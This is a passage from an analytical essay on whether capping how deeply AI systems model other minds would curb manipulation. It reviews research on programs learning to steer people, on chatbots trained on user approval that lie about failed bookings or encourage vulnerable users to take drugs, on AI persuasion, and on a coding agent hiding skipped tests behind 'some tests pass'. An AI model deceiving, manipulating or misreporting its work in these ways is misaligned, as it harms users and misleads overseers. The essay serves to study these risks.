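This way of learning is slow. The program would have to try 17 and 18 about 75 times each before the difference between their averages exceeded two standard errors, and 17 and 16 about 1,900 times each. With only 108 students, the data can't show for certain that 17 beats 16 in the wider population. If 16 is better, the program would end up looking like a depth-4 player. The result also depends on people's habits changing slowly enough for the averages to keep up. A student could work out the answer on paper much sooner, but a company with millions of users can run enough trials.

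The same method can teach a program to mislead. In Cai and Wang's message game, exaggerating paid about twice as well as telling the truth, so a program that tracked the average payoff for every combination of true number and message would end up mostly exaggerating. This isn't deception by the usual definition, because the program doesn't aim to cause a false belief, but the receivers would lose just as much as if it did.

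### Steering choices with smiley faces

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave an early demonstration that a machine can learn to steer real people. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if their choice had won a reward. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, and its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

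In simulations, the program got around the equal budgets by placing rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went back to the target. The program then placed a reward on the square they had just left, where they wouldn't find it.

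This method doesn't require a model of what the player thinks the program is doing, but it isn't purely model-free. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, too many to run with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore used data from 484 earlier players to train a small neural network to predict people's choices, then trained the program against this network. Because the network predicts choices, it is an opponent model, which puts the whole system at depth 1. A cap of 1 would therefore allow the system, and only a cap of 0 would rule it out.

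In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the program decided when the rare ones appeared. It had even less information about the individual this time. It received no data on how the person was doing, so it relied on what it had learned in training about people in general. It moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people make more mistakes. Even with so little information, the program had a small effect. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

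The third task was the ten-round trust game described earlier, with the program as the trustee, who decides how much to return to the investor. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. They then used the same training method but changed the reward, training the program to make both players' earnings equal. It again began by building trust, but used the larger investments to even out the totals.

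### Shaping what another agent learns

In machine learning, opponent shaping means choosing actions partly for their effect on what another agent learns. The usual example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two ordinary learners, each treating the other as part of the environment, almost always end up defecting.

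A player who copies the partner's last move changes what the partner learns. A partner that keeps defecting gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while one that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. A partner that learns only from its own payoffs will come to cooperate.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2018, called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

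V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the change the other agent will make in its next learning step, and η sets the size of that step. The change depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can choose a strategy that steers the other agent's learning to its own advantage.

To do this, the agent has to know the other agent's current strategy, what that agent is rewarded for and how it learns, but nothing about its beliefs. A later method, Advantage Alignment, doesn't need the other agent's exact strategy, but it has to observe that agent's moves and rewards well enough to estimate which moves are good for it. Model-free opponent shaping doesn't need a description of how the other agent learns. It treats the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game, plays that game many times against fresh learners, and keeps the strategy that earns the most reward.

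Modelling others more deeply seems to add little here. A LOLA agent is roughly at depth 1, since it models the other agent as a learner that doesn't model anyone. Foerster and colleagues found that an agent that modelled its partner as another LOLA agent gained no significant advantage over an ordinary LOLA agent. Most of these experiments test programs against other programs, and the closest to a test on people is the task with the smiley faces.

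### Rewarding a chatbot for pleasing people

A language model can't keep an average for every reply it might give, but training on feedback has a similar effect, making replies that earned approval more likely and those that earned disapproval less likely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model this way on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by another language model. The small model had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations.

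In one situation, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage users to take drugs or steal when they wanted that encouragement.

Most real people wouldn't reward a therapist for that. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy chats with only 2 per cent of users willing to do so. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as −1, sensible advice for everyone scores an average of 0.96 per user, while encouraging only the 2 per cent scores 1. That small difference was enough for training to produce the targeting. The susceptible users' background descriptions made them sound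 gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared when the descriptions left this out.

Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce it in the therapy chats, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model being trained then stopped lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

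The users were simulated and the conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such a reward, not how often this happens. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real use in *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

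However, among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and supplies the reward in training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the riskier answer a higher score. So real feedback contains at least some of the incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated. These results don't show that the incentive caused the risky conversations, since most of the users were already looking for validation.

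When beliefs were at risk, the assistant mostly agreed with what the user already thought and rarely made anything up. Agreeing with people is about the least demanding way to influence them, because it requires paying attention to what they have said but not modelling what they expect.

### How much it helps to know the person

If manipulation depended on a deep understanding of individuals, knowing more about them should make an AI much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested this in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Each person discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models that was trying to change their mind, and rated their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points various changes added to the average shift in opinion.

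| What changed | Shift without it | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| The model had information about the person | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| The instructions told the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| A second model picked the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training (projection) | 10.6 | 1.59 |

The information about the person included their starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. No way of using it added more than one point. Two strategies that rely on engaging with the listener also did worse than the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can": moral reframing, which puts the argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

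The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered much more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions. Many of the extra claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. People who talked to that model may still have come away with false beliefs that weren't needed to persuade them.

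The second model in the table learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. This depth-1 prediction was enough to make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

Models without the extra information could still read what people wrote, so the experiments don't show that a persuader can ignore its listener. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message the model had written. The results on personalisation conflict. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

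Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied manipulation more directly. They had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the others read a set of cards. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

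In the policy conversations, the tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses in the first version and 8.8 per cent in the second. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. With investments and supplements, the manipulative version did better on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and disparaging other people with more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict a system's influence.

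### Habit or hidden model

These systems may still model people, even if nobody designed them to. This is quite plausible for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people think and want. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before answering, it often used them to justify manipulating the user for the user's own good. That looks like reasoning about a person, although such notes don't always reflect what produces the answer.

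The trained model also gave different answers to two users who differed only in how dependent they sounded. A model of each user's mind would explain this, but so would a simple rule of encouraging anyone who sounds dependent.

To tell these apart, researchers could change the situation so that the old tactic fails, without giving the system new feedback. In the 11–20 game, they could announce that 20 can now win the bonus too. A program with a good model of people could work out that more of them will choose 19, and switch to 18 at once. The program with ten averages would keep requesting 17 until enough new payoffs came in. Researchers could test a chatbot with a user who sounds just as dependent as before but mentions that they are checking whether it flatters people. A system that follows the simple rule would still flatter this user.

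Researchers could also look for internal activity that tracks what the user believes rather than what is true, and alter that activity. If the system then chose a different tactic, its original tactic probably depended on a representation of the user's belief. The test would not show how many levels of beliefs about beliefs the system represents.

A depth cap would help only if the AI had a hidden model of the person that went deeper than the cap allows, and none of the results above require such a model. If the AI has no model of the person, the cap has nothing to limit. If its model only predicts how the person will react, that model is at depth 1, and a cap of 2 or 3 would not restrict it.

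### Taking away the reward

The two trustees that Dezfouli and colleagues trained suggest a different remedy. Since the reward determined whether the program exploited people or treated them fairly, developers could stop rewarding systems for changing people. This would work the same way whether a system models its users deeply or not at all.

A simple step is to get feedback from paid raters instead of users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the rater, so it can't learn to target individuals. It can still learn tricks that work on most people.

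Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022, go further. A reply can earn a good rating directly, because it is useful, or indirectly, by changing the user who gives the rating. A path-specific objective counts only the direct route. Let a be the reply, M(a) the user's beliefs after reading it, and R the rating. Ordinary training increases

R(a, M(a))

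Path-specific training increases

R(a, M(a₀))

where a₀ is a neutral reply. In effect, it scores each reply as if the user still had the beliefs that the neutral reply would have left them with.

In the failed booking example, a user might give an honest report of the error 4 points out of 10. They might give a false confirmation 9, because it makes them think they have a ticket, so ordinary training favours the lie. If the neutral reply is a plain statement that the booking failed, path-specific training scores the lie as a user who knew about the failure would, perhaps at 1 point. The honest report still gets 4, so training now favours it.

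But honest answers also work by changing beliefs. If a doctor's chatbot correctly tells a patient that a rash is harmless, the patient is grateful because they now believe it. If the answer is scored as if the patient had learned nothing, it gets very little credit. Designers therefore have to decide which beliefs a system may earn credit for changing. That decision would be hard in politics, because facts and evidence were the most persuasive part of what the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study said.

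The score is also hypothetical. A user who has read the lie can't give the rating they would have given if they hadn't been taken in, so developers have to estimate it. That requires a good causal model of how replies change people, which is close to the knowledge a cap is meant to keep out of the system. If the estimate is wrong, training will teach the system to exploit the error. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal of this kind is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

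Even a perfect path-specific objective removes only the system's incentive to change people. Without that incentive, the system may still shift a user's beliefs by accident, for instance through an agreeable manner it learned from its training text. Some influence also comes from the people who instruct the system, and changing its training doesn't change their reasons for wanting to persuade. In the UK experiments, a one-line instruction to be persuasive was enough to move opinions by about 8 points.

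## What an AI system would lose, and sometimes gain, under a cap

A cap that stops only some manipulation would still be worth having if it had no drawbacks. One drawback is that the AI system would understand ordinary conversation less well, because people leave out much of what they mean and rely on the listener to work it out.

### What "some" means

If a teacher says that some of the students passed, most listeners conclude that somebody failed, even though the sentence would also be true if all of them had passed. The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, explains this inference as reasoning about the speaker's choice of words.

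Suppose that either all the students passed or only some did, and that both are equally likely beforehand. The teacher says either "some passed" or "all passed". A literal listener rules out only what contradicts the sentence. "Some passed" contradicts neither possibility, so a literal listener who hears it still gives a probability of 1/2 to all the students having passed.

A speaker who models the literal listener prefers sentences that lead the listener to the truth. In the model, the speaker picks each sentence with a probability proportional to how strongly the listener would then believe the truth. If everybody passed, "all passed" produces a belief of 1 and "some passed" a belief of 1/2, so the speaker says "some passed" with probability

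(1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3

If only some passed, the speaker always says so. A listener who models this speaker and hears "some passed" can now use Bayes' rule:

P(all passed) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4

The literal listener is at depth 0, the speaker at depth 1 and the second listener at depth 2. A listener at depth 1 expects the speaker to pick a true sentence at random, and the same calculation gives "all passed" a probability of 1/3. In general, a listener at depth k gives it a probability of 1/(k + 2). The first two steps lower this from 50 to 25 per cent, and the next two lower it only to 17. If the speaker always picks the best sentence, a listener at depth 2 is certain that somebody failed, and further steps add nothing.

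A system capped at depth 1 might still get this example right, because "some" so often means "not all" that a language model can learn the pattern from common usage. Learned patterns help less with hints that people make up on the spot. If everyone knows that the login and payment pages were both broken, and a colleague reports having fixed the login page, the payment page is probably still broken. The words "login page" don't normally imply that, so the listener has to consider what the colleague would have said if both pages were fixed.

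### Teaching, requests and misunderstandings

Teachers depend on the same kind of reasoning. Suppose a student knows that a rule picks out either the even numbers from 1 to 10 or the multiples of four. The number 8 fits both rules, but 2 fits only the first. A tutor at depth 1 can predict that a 2 will tell the student which rule is meant, and so use it to illustrate "even numbers". A student at depth 2 who sees an 8 infers that the rule is multiples of four, because a tutor with even numbers in mind would have picked a clearer example. A careless tutor who picks 8 for "even numbers" therefore teaches this student the wrong rule, and a tutor needs depth 3 to predict that mistake.

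Working out what a user wants requires depth 1 or depth 2, depending on the evidence. A system that sees someone decline every meeting before ten o'clock can infer a dislike of early meetings at depth 1, since the person isn't trying to tell the system anything. But when people make a request, they expect the reader to fill in the gaps. A user who asks a coding agent to make the tests pass assumes the agent will fix the program and leave the tests alone. To recognize this, the agent has to consider what the user expects of it, which is depth 2.

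Suppose the agent has run 10 of 40 tests without a failure, and reports that "some tests pass". A user at depth 2 will conclude that others failed. The agent can foresee this only by modelling a user who is interpreting its choice of words, which again takes depth 3. So a system with a cap of 2 could understand a user's hints, but couldn't foresee what people might infer from its own wording. A fixed rule, such as always giving the number of tests run and passed, would prevent this misunderstanding without extra depth, but developers would have to think of such rules in advance.

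### Where the gains level off in simulations

These examples show which step a task needs, but not how much that step helps. Simulations can measure this, because the programmer sets each agent's depth. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had agents play four competitive games repeatedly against opponents one step shallower.

The simplest agents, at depth 1, track the opponent's past moves and choose the best reply. In rock–paper–scissors, such an agent plays scissors against someone who keeps playing paper. An opponent at depth 2 foresees the scissors and plays rock, and an agent at depth 3 foresees the rock and plays paper.

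Agents at depths 2 and 3 clearly beat opponents one step below them. At depth 4 the advantage was marginal, and at depth 5 it had practically gone, so the faster learner usually won. The gains levelled off at the same depth with five moves as with three, even though predictions start to repeat sooner with three. In the fourth game, which required planning, each player had five tokens worth 1 to 5 and could bid each one once. On a scale from −1 to 1, an agent at depth 4 averaged more than 0.1 only against opponents that didn't learn at all.

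The reason is that the shallower agent could change its approach. When none of a depth-3 agent's predictions about a deeper opponent came true, it lost confidence in them and went back to playing like a depth-1 agent. The opponent adjusted, its play became predictable again, and the shallower agent returned to depth 3. This switching made the shallower agent hard to exploit. A victim that can't adapt may lose far more, as the receiver in the ultimatum game did before it had an alarm.

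Competitive games are also a poor measure of usefulness, since whatever one player wins the other loses. Negotiation is closer to what people want from an assistant. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) studies agents playing Coloured Trails, a board game in which each agent uses coloured chips to move towards a goal hidden from the other. The agents took turns proposing chip swaps, and a good swap could help both.

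Two agents at depth 1 did surprisingly well as long as both adjusted to each other's offers. But each could do better for itself by adjusting less, and if neither adjusted at all, the talks failed. An agent at depth 2 kept the talks from failing by accommodating its partner, but a stubborn partner at depth 1 then took the larger share. Agents at depth 3 usually got more than partners at depth 2. Two agents at depth 3 shared the gains about evenly, and what was best for each was also best for the pair. But their best joint score was lower than that of two agents at depth 1, partly because they haggled for longer.

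In Groningen, 27 students played eight games against agents at each depth. They averaged 60 points more than the depth 1 agents and 50 points fewer than the depth 2 agents. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the depth 3 agents, and the deals in those games tended to waste less of the possible joint gain. In this experiment, a cap at depth 2 would therefore have given people the partner that did best at their expense. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a shallower system is always safer for the person negotiating with it.

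The students' offers also looked more like depth-3 reasoning when they played the depth-3 agent, although nobody had told them the agents differed. A relative cap based on their play against a shallower agent would soon have been out of date.

Modelling others more deeply helps more when circumstances change. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) compared a game whose board and goals stayed the same with versions in which the goals, or both, kept changing. Going beyond depth 1 brought little benefit when nothing changed, because agents could learn from experience which offers the others accepted. It helped more when the game kept changing, because past offers were then a poor guide to what the others would accept. An assistant that reorders the same office supplies every month would therefore lose little under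 a cap of 1, while one that answers complaints from strangers would lose more.

The depth at which gains level off varies between games. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) again found diminishing returns beyond depth 3, in a simpler negotiation game. But the 2015 study cites simulations of randomly generated games by Franke and Galeazzi, in which each level kept its advantage over the one below. It also cites work by Devaine and colleagues in which only the deepest agents survived in hide-and-seek. In a cooperative game, the same researchers found a stable population with one third of agents at depth 2 and the rest at depth 3. This suggests that any benefit from great depth comes mainly from beating other people.

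### Adding steps to a language model

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested what language models gain from extra steps of predicting their opponents. Their method runs the model separately to predict what each opponent will do, then gives it those predictions before it chooses. Their K = 2 is about depth 1 on the scale used here, and K = 3 is about depth 2. This matches GPT-4's first guesses in a guessing game, which implied a depth of 0.25 when the model answered directly, 1.18 at K = 2 and 1.89 at K = 3.

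In this game, five players aimed for 0.8 times the average, and several could win the same round. In a second game, five residents of a town in drought bid each day for a single ration of water and tried to survive for ten days.

| | No added step | One added step | Two added steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing rounds won against unaided opponents | 43% | 82% | 77% |
| Guessing rounds won against opponents with one added step | 4% | 52% | 60% |
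| Days survived against unaided opponents | 5.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Days survived against opponents with one added step | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.3 |

The first step made a large difference in both games. The second seems to have helped only against opponents that had taken the first step. Each percentage comes from 100 rounds, so the small differences between one step and two in the guessing game could be due to chance.

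Not all of the first gain comes from depth. When Zhang and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to predict the other players before choosing, which is also one step, it won an average of 40 per cent of rounds against seven kinds of opponent, compared with 16 per cent without this instruction and 65 per cent with the full method. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the same prediction more carefully, which a cap would still allow. The full method also processed about eight times as much text per game as the unaided model.

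Results were mixed in tasks closer to an assistant's work. In a negotiation game, the full method won 59 per cent of games, compared with 54 per cent when the model reasoned step by step and 39 per cent when it answered directly. In simulated social situations graded by GPT-4, the added step made no significant difference to GPT-4o, probably because GPT-4o already took that step unprompted. It raised the overall score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, from 2.98 to 3.52, about the same as GPT-4o's unaided 3.51. Today's models are far stronger, so prompting would probably help them less, but a cap would remove steps they now take unprompted.

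Taking more steps can also make a model's strategies repeat in a cycle. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had an older model, Llama 2, play Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. When the model answered only the strategy one level below, as in level-k, its strategies repeated every three rounds. Each one beat the level below but could lose to the level below that. The model's assumptions about its opponents mattered more here than the number of steps it took. The level-k method scored 1 on a measure of how much an opponent could gain by knowing the strategy, while a method that prepared for a mixture of all the lower levels, much like a cognitive hierarchy, scored 0.22.

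A better score doesn't prove that a model represents its partner, since it may just be producing plausible conversation. *Mind or Message?* (2026) tests for this by combining negotiations between language models with hypothetical questions about the partner, so that a bad deal can be traced to a particular mistake about what the partner wants. Developers would need similar tests with real users to find out how much a cap would impair an assistant or a coding agent.

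### When fewer steps are better

A cap could improve a system that reasons too deeply for its company. In the guessing game with two thirds, a player at depth 10 writes 0.87. The average guesses that Zhang and colleagues collected from earlier experiments show how badly that would do:

| Group | Average guess | Winning number | Closest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 35.1 | 23.4 | 2 |
| Classroom | 26.8 | 17.9 | 3 |
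| Newspaper readers | 23.1 | 15.4 | 3 |
| Internet newsgroup | 22.2 | 14.8 | 3 |
| Theorists | 17.2 | 11.4 | 4 |

The depth-10 guess misses the winning number by more than ten, even among theorists. A system that stopped at depth 3 would guess 14.8, which is within four of it in every group except the laboratory group. There the guess would miss by almost nine, and stopping at depth 2 would bring it much closer.

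However, a system that can reason deeply doesn't have to act on its deepest prediction. The agents in the competitive games of de Weerd and colleagues keep a confidence, c, in each depth of prediction about the opponent, and update it after every game:

new c = (1 − λ) × c + λ if the prediction was right

new c = (1 − λ) × c if it was wrong

Here λ is how fast the agent learns. If λ is 0.6 and c is 0.9, a correct prediction raises c to 0.96 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.36. The agent raises its confidence in a deeper prediction only if the shallower ones were wrong, which makes it less likely to overestimate its opponent. In the guessing game, such an agent would gain little from a cap, provided it plays often enough to learn about the others.

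Extra steps can also undermine cooperation. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 play the prisoner's dilemma against itself ten times at each setting. With no added steps, both players cooperated every time. With one added step each, they betrayed each other in three games, and with two, they did so in all ten. A cap would have left both players better off.

Modelling others deeply helps agents see through bluffs, but it can also make them see trickery where there is none, like the overly cautious agents mentioned earlier. Alon calls this overmentalising and finds that it harms the agents themselves. The finding goes against the common assumption that paranoid people lack a working theory of mind. Alon suggests that mistaking a cooperative task for a competitive one may trigger it. An assistant that overmentalises might suspect that a user who asks the same question twice is trying to catch it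 out, when the user has only lost the first answer. A cap would make such mistakes less likely, but it would also make real bluffs harder to spot.

### Protecting users from scammers

Spotting bluffs matters when an assistant screens its user's calls and messages, because the cap doesn't apply to the people calling and writing. For example, a caller might claim to be from the bank and ask the user to move their savings to a "safe account". The caller only has to predict that the user will believe this, which is depth 1. An assistant at depth 2 can work out why a thief would say it and warn the user.

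A more careful thief expects suspicion, and tries to seem honest by first giving the user the sound advice never to reveal a PIN to anyone, even the bank. This takes depth 3, and in a level-k model only an assistant at depth 4 would expect it. An assistant therefore has to reason one step deeper than a scammer to anticipate the scammer's reasoning. A relative cap would be particularly unhelpful here, because an assistant limited to its user's depth would miss the same tricks as the user.

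If developers capped only what a system works out about its user and left it free to reason about strangers, it could still learn how to fool that user. The thief's plan includes a prediction of what the user will believe, and an assistant that reconstructs the plan has to reconstruct that prediction too.

Some defences need much less depth. An assistant can look up the bank's real telephone number, learn from reported cases that requests to move money to a safe account are usually fraud, or use an alarm that reacts to unfamiliar behaviour without explaining it. In the competitive games that de Weerd and colleagues studied, no opponent, whatever its depth, can on average beat a player who chooses at random, but that wouldn't be an acceptable way for an assistant to decide which callers to believe. Extra depth helps most with tricks that nobody has reported yet. If the value of extra depth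 levels off as it did in those games, a defender at depth 4 could keep up with most scammers.

### The same steps make deception possible

The central difficulty with a cap is that the steps that make a system useful are also the ones that let it deceive:

| Depth | What the step adds | Deception it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting what a user will do or approve of | Lying to someone who is trusting |
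| 2 | Understanding hints and incomplete requests | Posing as a harmless partner |
| 3 | Foreseeing how people will interpret the system's words | Misleading a suspicious person with the truth |
| 4 or more | Little in most of these simulations | Little against opponents who adapt |

A coding agent that foresees how a user will misread "some tests pass" can avoid the phrase, or use it to hide that it skipped 30 tests. Both require the same prediction, so a cap that prevented the deception would also stop the agent from avoiding the misunderstanding. An AI system would lose very little under a cap of 4, but it could still carry out every deception in the first three rows of the table.

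Negotiation shows the same overlap. In the 2015 study by de Weerd and colleagues, agents at depths 1 and 2 made offers they expected their partner to accept. Agents at depth 3 also made offers they expected their partner to reject, to change the partner's beliefs and get a better counteroffer. Such an offer may honestly show the other side what the agent needs, or it may be a bluff. Zhang and colleagues warn that their prompting method could lead to manipulation where a system's goals differ from its user's, for example in advertising.

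Depth 3 was also enough to train agents to deceive. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) trained agents to play soldiers who hide which team they are on. A soldier who shoots at the enemy's general gives away their team only if an onlooker knows that the soldier can see the general. Each agent therefore had to estimate what the others thought it had seen, and earned a bonus for actions likely to mislead them. Aitchison and colleagues limited the agents to second-order theory of mind, or depth 3, because the 2013 simulations had found little benefit in going deeper. Under that cap, the agents learned to deceive the other players and did better in the game.

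## Measuring how deeply a language model reasons about others

Aitchison and colleagues knew how deeply their agents reasoned because they had built the limit into them. Researchers usually infer a language model's depth of reasoning from its choice in a game. This method fails in the many games where players who reason to different depths make the same choice.

Suppose two people must divide three books and two hats, and every item is worth something to both of them. Each writes down a claim. If both claims can be met, both people get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. The best response to any claim is to ask for everything it leaves. If a level-0 player, who gives the matter no thought, claims two books and a hat, a level-1 player claims the other book and the other hat. A level-2 player expects that and makes the same claim as the level-0 player.

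Zhang and Sarkar use a general form of this example to criticise the negotiation game in which Zhang and colleagues had tested their prompting method. Researchers can count who wins such a game, but they can't read a player's depth from the claims. For that, a game has to meet a condition that Zhang and Sarkar call level-k distinguishability. It holds up to depth K if

a(k₁) ≠ a(k₂) whenever 0 ≤ k₁ < k₂ ≤ K

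This means that no two depths up to K lead to the same action. A game with n actions can separate at most n depths, from 0 to n − 1, because once the sequence of best responses has passed through all n actions, it has to return to one of them. The division game separates only two depths.

### A game with ten different answers

The 11–20 game distinguishes reasoning depths from 0 to 9, but it has two drawbacks as a test for language models. It probably appears in their training data, and each further step of reasoning lowers the chosen number by 1, so a model that detects this pattern can continue it without reasoning about the other player.

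Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed a game called Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. Players earn the number they pick, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's number and another 3 if it is 7 more than their right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-k player expects both neighbours to be at level k − 1.

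| Depth | Expects neighbours to pick | Earnings from going 3 lower | Earnings from going 7 higher | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 27 | – | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 24 | – | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 21 | – | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 25 | – | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 22 | – | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| 8 | 19 | 26 | – | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | 23 | – | 13 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 | 20 |

A dash means that the number would be above 20. A player at depth 4 doesn't go down to 8 because the 10 points for undercutting would bring the total only to 18, and picking 20 always earns 20 even without a bonus. Choosing 18 is worth 21 with the smaller bonus.

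The sequence from depth 0 to depth 9 is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. At depth 10 it returns to 20, so an answer of 20 could mean either depth 0 or depth 10. A model that had only learned to subtract 3 would follow 11 with 8, 5 and 2, and be wrong from depth 4 onwards.

### Ten steps on request

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek have since released newer models, and at least Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 are no longer their developers' best.

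Besides Ring 11–20, the models played three two-person games. The request game is the 11–20 game with numbers from 50 to 70 and a main bonus for undercutting by 2. In the auction, both players pay what they bid, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. In the demand game, players ask for shares of a prize of 20, and if their demands total more than 20, the player who asked for less still gets 80 per cent of what they asked for. All three games distinguish reasoning depths from 0 to 10, but almost every step is the same size, so only Ring 11–20 can expose a model that is just continuing a pattern.

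In one condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, so the right answer required a depth of 1 to 10. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to infer the level. Each model played 20 times at each depth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the level stated and then with it inferred.

| Model | Request game | Auction | Demand game | Ring 11–20 |
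|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the level was stated, three of the models were usually right, even at depths far beyond those people show in games. Gemma began to fail at depths 9 and 10. Sonnet scored much lower because it consistently stopped one step short beyond depth 4, though in every game at least 91 per cent of its answers were within one step of the target.

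Sonnet's shortfall may reflect the experiment's wording or a miscount rather than a limit on its reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents up to level 3 in words, for example as "a basic strategic thinker", and identified higher ones by number. The shortfall began exactly where the wording changed, so the experiment can't show whether the wording or the higher level caused it. Sonnet's written reasoning also consisted of correct best responses, but too few of them, as one would expect if it had miscounted. A miscount of one step matters for a cap, because caps of 2 and 3 differ by only one step.

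The scores for inferred levels measure depth less well than they seem to. A model that sees its opponent repeatedly pick 60 in the request game only has to pick 58. That takes one step of reasoning, whether the opponent reached 60 through five steps or out of habit. A depth-1 player could therefore get full marks at every target depth, much as the program with ten running averages passed for a depth-3 player.

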